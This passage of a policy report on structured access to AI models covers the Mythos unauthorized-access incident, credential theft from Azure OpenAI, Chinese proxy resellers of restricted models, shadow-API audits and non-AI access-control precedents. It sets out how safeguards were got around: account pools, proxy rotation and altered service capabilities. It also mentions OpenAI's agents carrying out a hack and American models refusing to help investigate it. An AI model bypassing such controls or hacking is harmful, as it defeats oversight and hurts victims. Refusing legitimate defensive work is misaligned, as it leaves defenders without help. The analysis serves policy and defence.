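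The group used Mythos regularly, showed screenshots and a live demonstration to Bloomberg, and still had access when the story appeared. Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) says the group did not use the model for cybersecurity purposes. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access went beyond the vendor's environment or affected its core systems.

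A server should check whether a login has permission to use a restricted model, so that knowing the model's address isn't enough. If the reports are right, that check was missing from the vendor's environment or too broad, so a login meant for other work also gave access to Mythos. Anthropic's monitoring also failed to end the access for two weeks, although it could presumably have detected requests to Mythos from a vendor that had no reason to send them.

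The vendor supplied Anthropic, so it falls outside the chain from developer to end user. Anthropic had carefully chosen which customers could use Mythos, but a contractor's employee could access it without being one of them. The Next Web calls the incident a failure of vendor security as much as of model governance.

David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. That risk is a good reason for the caps on users that Anthropic later set for its higher tiers. The group needed only an insider and a good guess, which suggests that a well-funded intelligence service could have done the same. But the incident does not show, as Lindner also concluded, that China must already have the model if a random online forum did.

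### Stolen credentials

In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia over stolen access to its Azure OpenAI Service, which offers OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft calls the group Storm-2139. In February 2025 it named four of the defendants, from Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

According to Microsoft, members of the group searched public sources for login details that customers had left exposed. They used them to get into the accounts, altered what the AI services could do, and sold access along with instructions for making harmful images. The results included sexual images of celebrities who had not consented. Microsoft divided the network into creators who built the tools, providers who adapted and sold them, and users who made the images.

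The thieves did not have to pass an identity check because they used the access of Microsoft customers who had already passed one. OpenAI had developed the models, but Microsoft ran the service and had the customer accounts, so it was better placed to trace the thefts. The court let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation, and Microsoft said some members of the group then began blaming one another. This was a success for a cloud platform that had good records and could afford a lawsuit, but it came after the thefts had happened.

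Individual customers have fewer resources for dealing with account misuse. ABC7 San Francisco's *Martinez man says his AI was hacked as fraudulent charges racked up* (2026) describes a Californian who found unauthorised charges in euros on his bank account and traced them to his Claude account. Anthropic said the Claude app itself had not caused the problem. The charges alerted him, but a large company that already spends a great deal on AI might not notice an extra few hundred dollars, so a thief may prefer its credentials.

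### How transfer stations work

*Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) reports that about six tenants of an office building in Beijing sell access to Claude, ChatGPT and other American models. The American companies ban the use of these models in China, but the resellers advertise openly on GitHub, Telegram and the shopping site Taobao.

Chinese programmers call such services transfer stations. Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, and Lenhard both describe a supply chain in which different people usually do different jobs:

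1. Account merchants register accounts in bulk, using foreign phone numbers and virtual payment cards that pass American or European billing checks.
2. A pool operator collects dozens or hundreds of these accounts and spreads requests across them. When the developer bans one account, the pool switches to another.
3. A transfer station sells access to the pool and takes payment in yuan. The customer changes one web address in their software so that requests go to the station.
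4. The station forwards each request through one of the pool's accounts and returns the answer. The developer sees the station's network address instead of the customer's.

Qian found prices 70–90% below official prices. Lenhard saw one package offering $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan, or about $60. Sellers can charge so little because they collect free trial credits, divide a flat-rate $200 subscription among several customers, or pay with stolen cards. Some may also sell logs of customers' requests and the model's answers, which would be useful for training other models. Chinese developers described such sales, but Qian could not verify how common they are.

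The market is large, though nobody has a reliable count of its customers. Anthropic reported in February that one proxy network had managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Such networks spread their traffic across Anthropic's own API and other companies' cloud platforms, so no single ban can stop them.

In eight days of scanning data, the security company Team Cymru confirmed 10,867 servers that relay the requests, and it later confirmed more than 80,000, according to *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region* (Markovic, 2026). The first 10,867 were on 457 networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11% of them, so even a fully cooperative company could not have removed more than that share.

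Some of these servers may be less worrying than the total suggests. Almost all of the first group ran one of two free programs, and Qian notes that some Chinese developers build private relays because they don't trust the commercial ones with their data. Team Cymru also found 17 relays that had sent Anthropic's API 58 times as much data as they received from it. Team Cymru thought this might indicate large-scale automated querying, but could not read the requests. The ratio is weak evidence of distillation, because a coding tool can send long files with every request, while a distiller mainly wants long answers.

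Qian argues that Anthropic and the White House are wrong to describe proxies as a tool of a few Chinese laboratories, because professors, students, hobbyists and ordinary programmers use them too. If so, most of the traffic is probably harmless, which makes the harmful traffic harder to find. MITRE's *AI Service Proxies*, an entry in a catalogue of attack methods, warns that this mixture can hide malicious activity, and lists hacking and targeted phishing as possible uses besides distillation.

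The September advisory also described transfer stations as a grey market that evades both American and Chinese controls. The Next Web reports that when a developer blocked one route, the operators' systems automatically switched to another. Closing accounts one at a time may raise the resellers' costs, but it does little to interrupt the service.

Some end users may not know they are using a restricted model. In September, Anthropic accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of passing their customers' prompts to Claude and presenting Claude's replies as their own. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026) reports that this exposed sensitive military and government data. A Chinese-language news report, 金融界's *偷把用户请求转接Claude？* (2026), says Moonshot used 5,380 fraudulent accounts for more than 23 million exchanges between May and July.

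### What buyers of unofficial access received

A customer of a transfer station cannot easily check which model answered. For *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues bought access and compared the answers with those of the official services. They use the term "shadow API" for a service that sells indirect access through its own credentials, bypasses regional restrictions and does not disclose where it sends requests.

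The researchers began with papers from two large AI conferences in 2024. Of 92 projects whose published code used a language model API, 21 used a shadow API. The researchers then searched other code for the same web addresses, and found 17 services in all and 187 papers that relied on them. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the services, and four of the 17 had closed by the end of the study.

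The researchers then audited three popular services between September and December 2025, testing eight models on each for a total of 24 connections. In one "fingerprint" test, they sent each model a set of carefully chosen questions and compared its answers with those of known models.

Eleven of the 24 connections failed because their answers looked more like those of a different model. Three others matched the right model but differed substantially from the official version. In a separate trial with models the researchers controlled, the fingerprint test wrongly failed genuine connections 3% of the time. At that rate, 24 genuine connections would produce fewer than one false failure on average, so test errors are unlikely to explain 11 failures.

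| What the buyer ordered | What the answers resembled | Price compared with the official one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model | The same |
| GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B, another small open-weight model | 9% higher |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash, a newer model | About 7 times as high |

A service's price did not predict how much worse it performed. A service could also pass the fingerprint test and still give poor answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed on all three services but scored about 37% on a test of medical questions, compared with 83.82% through Google's own API. Zhang and colleagues think the services may have run the real model with less step-by-step reasoning to save money.

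Safety tests run through shadow APIs also gave misleading results. One jailbreak of Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 for harmfulness through the official API, but about 0.67 through the shadow APIs. In another test, GPT-5-mini scored twice as high through one shadow API as through the official one, though both scores were very low. A researcher who tested a model's safeguards through these services could have judged it safer or more dangerous than it was.

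Fake models partly help a developer trying to keep its model out of a region, because some of the buyers never reached the real one. But ten of the 24 connections passed the fingerprint test without a large deviation. The study covered only three services, which the researchers chose partly for their popularity, so the other 14 may be better or worse.

Buyers also give an unknown company everything they type. SOCRadar points out that employees may use cheap proxies without their employer's knowledge. A business could pay Anthropic for strict privacy protection and still have its code end up on a proxy operator's server.

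### What would strengthen the chain

Most of the proposed remedies either give someone upstream more information about the end user or make someone downstream responsible for that user, and some of the burden falls on honest users.

| Remedy | Cost to privacy | Cost in money | People it may shut out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing a user identifier along the chain | The developer can link one person's requests | Operators have to set up user accounts and keep records | People who want to use an app anonymously |
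| Shared detection | Small for network addresses, larger for prompts | Staff and software at each company | Honest users who share an address with a reseller |
| Contract duties and audits | Auditors may see customer records | Audits, which cost small vendors proportionally more | Customers of vendors that can't afford them |
| Legal duties for platforms and operators | Companies collect more identity documents | Compliance, which customers may end up paying for | People without suitable documents |
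| Bans on onward use | Little | Each organisation needs its own approval and staff | People who rely on a contractor or a finished product |

OpenAI lets operators attach user identifiers to requests. These don't have to reveal a name, since a homework app, for example, could give each student a random code. The identifiers help an honest operator that can't detect dangerous requests itself, but a transfer station could invent a new code for each request.

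Requiring real identity documents makes this kind of deception more expensive, but it may harm people who aren't responsible for it. According to Qian, agents for resellers travel to poorer countries in Africa and Latin America and recruit people to complete identity checks in person. Criminals could later use the same faces and documents to open fraudulent bank accounts. Sellers in an earlier black market for a different service, Worldcoin, offered iris scans from Cambodia and Kenya for under $30. At that price, an identity check would add little to a reseller's costs per customer if it had many customers.

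Shared detection works better against pools. Team Cymru gave the affected AI providers the addresses of the relays it found, without anyone having to share a customer's prompts. ASIS International reports that the White House also plans to tell American AI companies about foreign attempts at distillation and help the companies coordinate. But the addresses go out of date as resellers move. Seven of the 26 commercial sponsors of the most widely used relay program sell residential proxies, which make traffic appear to come from ordinary homes. Blocking those home addresses could cut off the people who live there.

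Contracts are more useful with vendors and cloud platforms, which want to keep the developer's business. A developer could require a vendor to give each employee a separate login, limit each login to named models and keep records of its use. An auditor could then test whether someone who guesses a model's address can get in. Such an audit might well have found the problem with Mythos before the Discord group did, and would have cost little compared with the model itself. A developer may not be able to impose strict terms on a cloud platform that brings it a large share of its sales.

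A platform with strict sign-up checks may lose customers to one with lax checks. A law that held every platform to the same standard could remove that disadvantage. It would work fairly well on American operators, because regulators can locate and fine them.

It would do much less about resellers abroad. Chinese law already requires AI services to register, but Zhang and colleagues found a valid corporate registration for only one of their 17 services. Qian says most small transfer stations escape punishment, though the risk grows with their size. Feldman argues that Washington has the tools to pursue resellers. Microsoft's lawsuit gives this some support, since an American court order disrupted Storm-2139, whose named members all lived abroad. But that group depended on a website that the court could let Microsoft seize. The reseller market has tens of thousands of relays on hundreds of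 networks, so it can survive the loss of any one of them.

Developers can forbid customers to pass on access to the most sensitive models. OpenAI bars Daybreak members from reselling or proxying access, enabling it for third parties, or building it into customer-facing applications or other downstream products. Reduced refusals are also off by default, and an administrator has to turn them on for particular projects or groups of employees, which makes a company less likely to expose them to its customers by accident.

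The ban makes OpenAI's checks more meaningful, because the organisation OpenAI approved is supposed to be the one using the model. But under the standard terms, a small hospital that relies on an outside security product can't benefit from Daybreak through that product. OpenAI refers companies that want to serve outside customers to a separate partner programme. It could not sensibly extend the ban to its ordinary models, because many businesses use them to build products for other people.

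Developers could also draw some customers away from resellers. Zhang and colleagues suggest lower prices and sponsored access for academics, and collaborations in which a co-author in a supported country runs the experiments on the official service. They also want developers to give customers a simple way to check whether an answer came from the model they paid for. Cheaper access would appeal to a student in Canada who uses a shadow API to save money, but a programmer in Shanghai who wants Claude would still have to use a transfer station.

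## What restriction achieves when similar models are available elsewhere

A programmer who can't get Claude can download another model that may be nearly as good instead of buying access from a reseller, and so can a criminal. The safety case for structured access therefore rests on the premise that someone refused by one developer cannot get the same capability elsewhere soon, cheaply and without conditions.

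Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools. Suppose criminals can break into 100 companies a year with the tools they have, and 130 with a new model. The marginal risk of releasing the model is 30 break-ins a year. If an equally capable model is already free to download, the marginal risk falls to about zero, even though the new model is just as dangerous. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreaks uses the same idea.

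Marginal risk is a sensible measure for one developer deciding whether to release one model, but it can mislead when every developer relies on it. If ten releases each add three break-ins, each release looks nearly harmless, but together they add 30.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, estimated that on 3 December open-weight models were about three months behind closed ones in general ability. He took the best open-weight model's score on an index designed for comparing models over time, then found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached that score. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier.

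The gap depends on when it is measured. It was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grows daily until somebody publishes a better model. Raschka also notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

The gap is wider in cybersecurity. The research group Epoch AI combines about fifteen tests into a cyber index, and most of them measure how well a model turns a flaw into a working attack. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) found that the best open-weight model on this index, Z.AI's GLM-5.3, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

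The UK's AISI got a slightly smaller figure from its own tests in July. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the earlier GLM-5.2 matched a closed model four months older on 70 short tasks. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

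Public benchmarks may make open-weight models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds open models four to six months behind on public ones, but eight to ten months behind on private ones. One likely reason is that developers can tune a model to questions they have seen.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) plots the cyber scores of models since early 2025 and finds Claude Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. This is a lead over the usual pace of progress, not over the nearest rival, so it is not another estimate of the open-weight gap.

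AISI warned in July that its figures could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat such a jump, but one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, soon did. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models performed similarly on three new simulated networks, though neither completed the hardest one. Mythos 5 is modestly better than Mythos Preview, which Glasswing's first partners received on 7 April, so those partners had at most 211 days before anyone could download a model of that class.

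The other two parts of the premise hold up poorly for open-weight models, which are cheap and impose few conditions. AISI estimated that a long attack run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with the closed models it compared. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cybersecurity or dual-use biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI set it. Once an open-weight model catches up in capability, a user refused access to a restricted model faces few other obstacles, so the case for restriction depends mostly on the time before then.

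### How much a lead is worth

Suppose defenders get a new model on day 0 and need 90 days to use it to find flaws, fix them and distribute the repairs. Attackers get an equivalent model when the defenders' lead runs out. The figures in this table are invented.

| Lead over attackers | Days left after repairs | Days attackers can exploit unrepaired flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 200 days | 110 | 0 |
| 90 days | 0 | 0 |
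| 60 days | 0 | 30 |
| None | 0 | 90 |

If repairs take 90 days, a 200-day lead leaves 110 days in which users are protected and attackers still lack the model. Defenders can use that time to search for flaws again or to help slower customers. A 90-day lead leaves no spare time, so any delay in the repairs exposes some users. It is still much better than no lead, which would give attackers 90 days to exploit the flaws.

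A lead also helps an organisation that will not finish preparing before it ends. If a water utility needs 365 days to prepare, a 200-day lead cuts its exposure from 365 days to 165. Even if defenders do nothing with the lead, fewer people can carry out attacks until it ends.

Defenders' lead can be longer than the gap Raschka measured, because he counts from a closed model's public release. Glasswing's partners had Mythos Preview two months before the public got Fable 5. But no developer controls when its own lead ends. Z.AI delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights because of the cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The delay gave defenders everywhere a little more time, but a less cautious company could have published immediately.

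### What defenders did with the time

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 after getting access to Mythos Preview. It had fixed roughly 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. This is the best evidence that defenders used the lead, because the figures are for bugs fixed, not just bugs found.

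It is less clear how much of this required a restricted model. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* attributes the change to both more capable models and Mozilla's better methods for directing them and filtering out noise. In February, Anthropic had already found 22 Firefox flaws with Opus 4.6, an earlier and less capable model. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity and sent fixes to hundreds of millions of users.

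Other partners reported large gains. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that Mythos Preview and similar models did the equivalent of a year's penetration testing in under three weeks. Epoch AI found that the number of high-severity and critical flaws recorded across 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May.

Epoch AI doesn't treat this surge as proof that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. Glasswing provided up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model did better than earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that the model's clear advance was in writing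 exploits, which also helps defenders check whether a suspected flaw is real.

OpenAI's results under Daybreak show the difference between finding flaws and fixing them. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two flaws that an attacker could combine in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Google fixed a high-severity V8 flaw as a result. OpenAI also found at least five flaws in a popular mobile operating system, three critical ones in a database and over 400 in the core of another operating system. In August it said it was working with partners to disclose and fix these, but did not say how many they had fixed.

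The programmer jyn thinks Glasswing and Daybreak did a lot of good before this ability became available for download. That seems right for Firefox, but for the 400 operating system flaws it depends on how many users had the fixes by November.

### Attackers with other options

Critics argue that restriction mostly harms honest users because attackers can use something else. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, made this argument in June 2026, while the government's order kept Fable 5 offline. He had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found only risks that other public models, including Chinese ones, also posed, according to Winnipeg Free Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*. He said "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the order, and that it would hurt the United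 States in its race with China.

Stamos is persuasive about the jailbreak that led to the order. Anthropic also said that less capable models could find the same flaws, so taking Fable 5 away from everyone did little to keep that ability from attackers. But his argument doesn't show that attackers could get all of Mythos's capabilities elsewhere. In tests the following month, AISI found that the best open-weight model matched closed models from November and February. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at cybersecurity than the strongest closed American models.

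Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports tests suggesting that GPT-5.5-Cyber was as good as Mythos at finding flaws and writing exploits. An attacker whom Anthropic had refused access to Mythos could not use GPT-5.5-Cyber instead, because OpenAI restricted access to it too.

The effect of restriction also depends on the attacker's skill. A person quoted in Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) said that Mythos could find more with a weaker prompt, while earlier models needed more detailed instructions. Experts may therefore do nearly as well with an older model, but beginners would get less out of it, so restricting the newer model hinders beginners more.

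Restrictions burden defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the hack by OpenAI's agents after American models refused to help, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The refusals protected nobody in this case, and they led Hugging Face to a model whose developer could not restrict how it was used.

Many attackers may not need a better model. Sanabria (2026) wrote in September, in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, that attackers were using AI for phishing and cloning websites, but that he had seen no increase in attacks on previously unknown flaws. His best guess was that attackers could still find plenty of easy targets with years-old flaws. If so, restricting advanced exploit writing would not affect most ordinary cybercrime.

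Strong open-weight models have begun to test both arguments. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thought GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Anthropic's Mythos. More than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, he wrote that little seemed to have changed, and concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos in April.

A wave of critical flaws in widely used software followed, which people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but was nervous about it, and doubted that "fine" was the right word for such an expensive change in how people maintain software. The wave doesn't show whether he was right, because disclosures also rise when defenders find and repair flaws. The calm before it doesn't show that an April release would have been harmless either, because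 by then defenders had had about half a year to prepare.

### When the delay is worth its cost

The case for restricting an ability is strongest when attackers can't yet get it elsewhere and defenders can protect against it in the meantime. In April 2026, developing difficult exploits and carrying out long attacks on networks met both conditions. The case is much weaker for finding simple flaws, writing phishing messages and investigating break-ins, because other models already do these well enough that blocking them mostly inconveniences people who follow the rules.

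A head start is less useful in biology, where defences take longer to build, but restriction can still delay harm if other models don't offer the same help. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models in its comparison, so restriction may already fail to delay some of that harm.

Cybersecurity defenders also have to distribute fixes quickly, because a published fix can show attackers where the flaw was. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to Firefox users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. One of these attacks let the attacker take files from a user's computer if the user simply visited a website. Faster updates would have helped those users, but keeping Mythos from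 attackers would not have.

The number of flaws that partners find is therefore a poor measure of whether they used their time well. More useful measures would be the share of the serious flaws they had repaired when a comparable open-weight model came out, and the number of users who had installed the updates. Researchers could also run Kimi K3.1 Pro on the April and November versions of the partners' software and of similar software from companies outside the programmes. If the partners used their lead well, the model should find far fewer serious flaws in their November versions than in their April ones, and the drop should be larger than at the other companies.

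Even that result would not show whether the partners needed exclusive access to a better model or just more money and staff. Researchers could test this by running an older public model on the same code with the same budget. If it found most of the same flaws, the funding probably mattered more than the restricted model.

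## Controlled access to dual-use capabilities outside AI

Owners of dangerous or sensitive technology limited how others used it long before anyone hosted a language model. *Structured access* presents hosted AI as one case of this practice and gives the example of laboratories that synthesize DNA to order. Governments and research bodies have set similar limits on genetic data, satellite navigation, supercomputers and satellite images. Controls on DNA synthesis and genetic data have become stricter over time. The limit on satellite navigation ended in 2000, and those on supercomputers and satellite images were loosened as substitutes appeared.

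### DNA made to order

A biologist who needs a gene can send its sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and ships it. Most customers use the service for ordinary research, but it could also help someone make a dangerous virus. Because the company owns the synthesis machine, it can check each order before filling it. It checks who the customer is and looks for "sequences of concern", stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins.

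The US government first advised companies to do this in 2010. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) describes how the advice stayed voluntary until an executive order made screening a condition of federal research funding. In May 2025 another executive order told agencies to revise or replace those rules. The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, is a non-profit security organisation.)

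Under the new policy, anyone who takes federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from approved suppliers. To qualify, a supplier has to:

- send every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA) to a screening service that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, has verified
- verify the customer
- report flagged orders to the authorities
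- keep records for at least eight years.

According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the earlier rules relied mainly on suppliers to vouch for themselves. NIST will now also test suppliers by simulating attacks. The penalties for buyers are heavier than those for AI users, who usually lose only their account if they break a developer's rules. A buyer who breaks the synthesis rules can lose federal funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university.

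The policy takes full effect in October 2027 and does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. NTI says that a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. Some companies that do screen have asked for regulation, partly because they have to compete with suppliers that don't. In June 2026 leaders of American DNA manufacturers and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026)). Bills in both houses of Congress would go further than the policy, but neither has become law.

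American rules are also limited to the United States. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand have their own efforts, and *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that US rules could spread through trade, because foreign suppliers want American customers. That seems plausible for large suppliers, but a small one that sells only in its own country could ignore the US rules.

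Screening software has done well in recent tests. Horvitz (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, tested four programs that their makers had recently patched to detect proteins redesigned by AI. The test used AI to redesign proteins of concern so that their sequences looked unfamiliar, then broke the sequences into short pieces. Two programs reliably detected pieces as short as 50 nucleotides, which exceeded the standard in the US framework, and the other two improved after an upgrade.

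But a supplier also has to run the software, investigate its alarms and turn down the sale. In an exercise reported in 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) placed test orders that careful screening should have stopped, and 36 of 38 suppliers shipped them. The 2030 targets in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad et al., 2026) are for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and for 90% to identify sequences of concern in realistic tests.

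They also want enough secrecy that an attacker can't easily tell which suppliers would let an order through. This secrecy does very little harm to honest customers, since they still get the DNA they ordered. By contrast, the hidden limits that Anthropic briefly placed on Fable 5 could make a customer's answers worse.

The bigger problem is benchtop synthesisers, which let laboratories print DNA themselves instead of ordering it all from a company. The US government described these machines as "increasingly common" in the Federal Register (2023). The new policy requires them to refuse any job that a verified screening service hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. This implements the hardware "locks" that Shevlane mentioned in his chapter.

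The requirement covers only new machines. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University worries about the many machines already in use, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese-language account of an article in *Science*. The policy encourages but doesn't require manufacturers to buy back old machines or offer trade-ins. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the policy but thought parts of its wording left gaps, and Drew Endy of Stanford University doubted that NIST would get enough money for its new duties.

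Manufacturers may still have some control over older machines through the supplies those machines need. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security recommends that they limit sales of proprietary reagents, the chemicals that only their machines use, to legitimate customers, even if nobody checked the customer when the machine was first sold. A manufacturer could then cut off a suspicious owner by refusing to sell them more, as long as nobody else sells a compatible reagent.

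### Genetic data

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) launched its Database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP) in 2006. It holds genetic and medical data from research participants. To see individuals' records, a scientist must describe a project, get an official at their institution to sign the application, and get approval from an NIH committee, which checks that the project fits what participants agreed to. The scientist must also promise not to identify anyone or pass the data on.

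For years NIH mostly let approved scientists download dbGaP data, so it relied on them to keep their promises. It barred one professor at Cleveland State University after he used the data for research on race and intelligence that his application hadn't covered. Checks on his identity and employer didn't prevent this, because both were genuine.

In 2008 researchers showed that they could use a person's DNA profile to work out whether that person had taken part in a study, even when they had only the study's summary statistics. NIH then put many of these statistics behind its application process, but made most of them public again in 2018. In 2025 it tightened security requirements for scientists' computers and barred institutions in China, Russia and four other countries from its controlled genetic data. It has also moved many large datasets to cloud platforms, where scientists can analyse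 them without taking a copy.

UK Biobank, which holds data on about 500,000 British volunteers, also moved from handing out copies to controlling access, and then had a serious breach. From 2012, it let approved researchers download data with names and other direct identifiers removed. They signed an agreement to delete their copies when their projects ended. In 2021 it opened a cloud platform, and the largest files, such as whole genome sequences, could be used only there. In 2024 it made the platform the default for nearly all its data and marked its files as non-downloadable.

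Researchers still had to take their results out, because journals require tables and statistics. Nothing checked whether a file labelled as results contained volunteers' records.

On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher warned UK Biobank that somebody was selling its data on Xianyu, a Chinese online marketplace. According to UK Biobank's *Oversight Committee Report* (2026), staff found more than 160 listings that mentioned the biobank. Most offered either help with analysis or already public statistics, but three appeared to offer individuals' records. One described data on all 500,000 participants.

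In two of the three cases, the hospital said someone outside the approved project had used a registered colleague's login. UK Biobank believes the people responsible altered the data so they could export it. Checking the registered researcher's identity couldn't have stopped someone else from using the login, because neither that check nor a security key shows who is at the laptop.

UK Biobank could trace samples by comparing them with the data it had given each project. This did not always settle who was responsible. In the third case, identifiers in a screenshot pointed to a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, but a dataset from the seller matched a project in Shanghai. UK Biobank banned Chao-Yang and a partner hospital while it continued to investigate.

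Alibaba, which owns the website, and the British and Chinese governments helped get the sellers' listings taken down quickly. UK Biobank believes nobody bought the data, and it knows of no case in which someone identified a volunteer from its data without the volunteer's help. It acknowledges that much of its account depends on what the institutions told it, which it could not independently verify.

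UK Biobank shut the platform to every researcher, including the great majority who had done nothing wrong. In June it said it would not reopen the platform until it could check files before researchers exported them, probably by hand at first. It planned to introduce automated checks in early 2027.

One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said that keeping individual records on the platform fixes a weakness "built on trust". The breach supports this only if the platform also checks what data leaves it. The platform also cannot protect copies that researchers downloaded before 2024. Digital Health's *Health data from UK Biobank listed for sale on Chinese website* reports that researchers had already accidentally published volunteers' data online dozens of times. UK Biobank now plans to audit whether researchers on finished projects have deleted their copies.

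### The degraded GPS signal

The US government owns the Global Positioning System (GPS) satellites. Each satellite broadcasts the time, and a receiver calculates its distance from the satellite using how long the signal took to arrive. In 1990, the Pentagon began making the civilian signal less accurate, under a policy called Selective Availability, so that an enemy could not use it to aim weapons.

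Selective Availability worked mainly by making the GPS satellites' clocks slightly wrong. Radio waves travel about 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, so a clock error of 100 billionths of a second changes the measured distance by 30 metres. Civilian receivers were accurate only to within about 100 metres. Military receivers used secret keys to remove the error.

The Pentagon offered a less accurate GPS signal to everybody and a more accurate one to approved users, much as an AI developer does with a vetted tier. But it could not check who used the civilian signal, because GPS receivers send nothing back to the satellites.

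Civilians got round the errors with a simple method called differential GPS. Suppose a receiver at a lighthouse measures a satellite as 30 metres farther away than it really is. The lighthouse's position is known, so its equipment can calculate the error and broadcast a correction. A nearby ship's receiver subtracts 30 metres from its own measurement, because the false clock affects both receivers equally. The method also removed some natural errors and could bring accuracy to within a few metres.

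By the late 1990s the US Coast Guard was broadcasting free corrections for the errors the Pentagon deliberately added to civilian GPS signals, so one part of the government was undoing another part's restriction. The Pentagon had itself turned the errors off during the 1991 Gulf War, when it was short of military receivers and many of its troops carried civilian ones.

President Clinton ended Selective Availability on 1 May 2000. He said civilian users would be able to locate themselves up to ten times more accurately, and that the military had shown it could deny the signal in a particular region when necessary. In 2007 the government announced that its next generation of satellites would not have the feature. The Pentagon gave up a restriction that anyone could correct for, but it still encrypts the military signals, which require a key to use.

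### Supercomputers under guard

In the 1980s only a few companies, nearly all of them American or Japanese, could build a supercomputer. The United States wanted to sell the machines abroad but feared that buyers would use them to design nuclear weapons or break codes. It therefore allowed some exports under safeguard plans, which could require guards, passwords, a log of every job, limits on who could use the machine, and inspections by American officials.

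India wanted a Cray X-MP/24 to forecast the monsoon. In 1987 the United States agreed to sell it a less powerful model, the X-MP/14, on condition that India did not use it for weapons work. The restriction gave India a good reason to develop a substitute. India set up its own supercomputer centre in 1988, and by 1991 the centre had built PARAM, a machine made of many processors working together.

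Monitoring how such a machine was used was harder than guarding it. Weather forecasting and weapons design both involve simulating how fluids move, so an inspector could not tell the purpose of a long fluid simulation from a log. The inspector would have had to understand the program and its data. AI developers have the same difficulty with a request to write an exploit, but they receive millions of requests, while the inspector had one machine to watch.

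Some buyers avoided safeguards altogether. In 1996 the American company Silicon Graphics shipped computers to Chelyabinsk-70, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, without the necessary licence. The company pleaded guilty in 2003.

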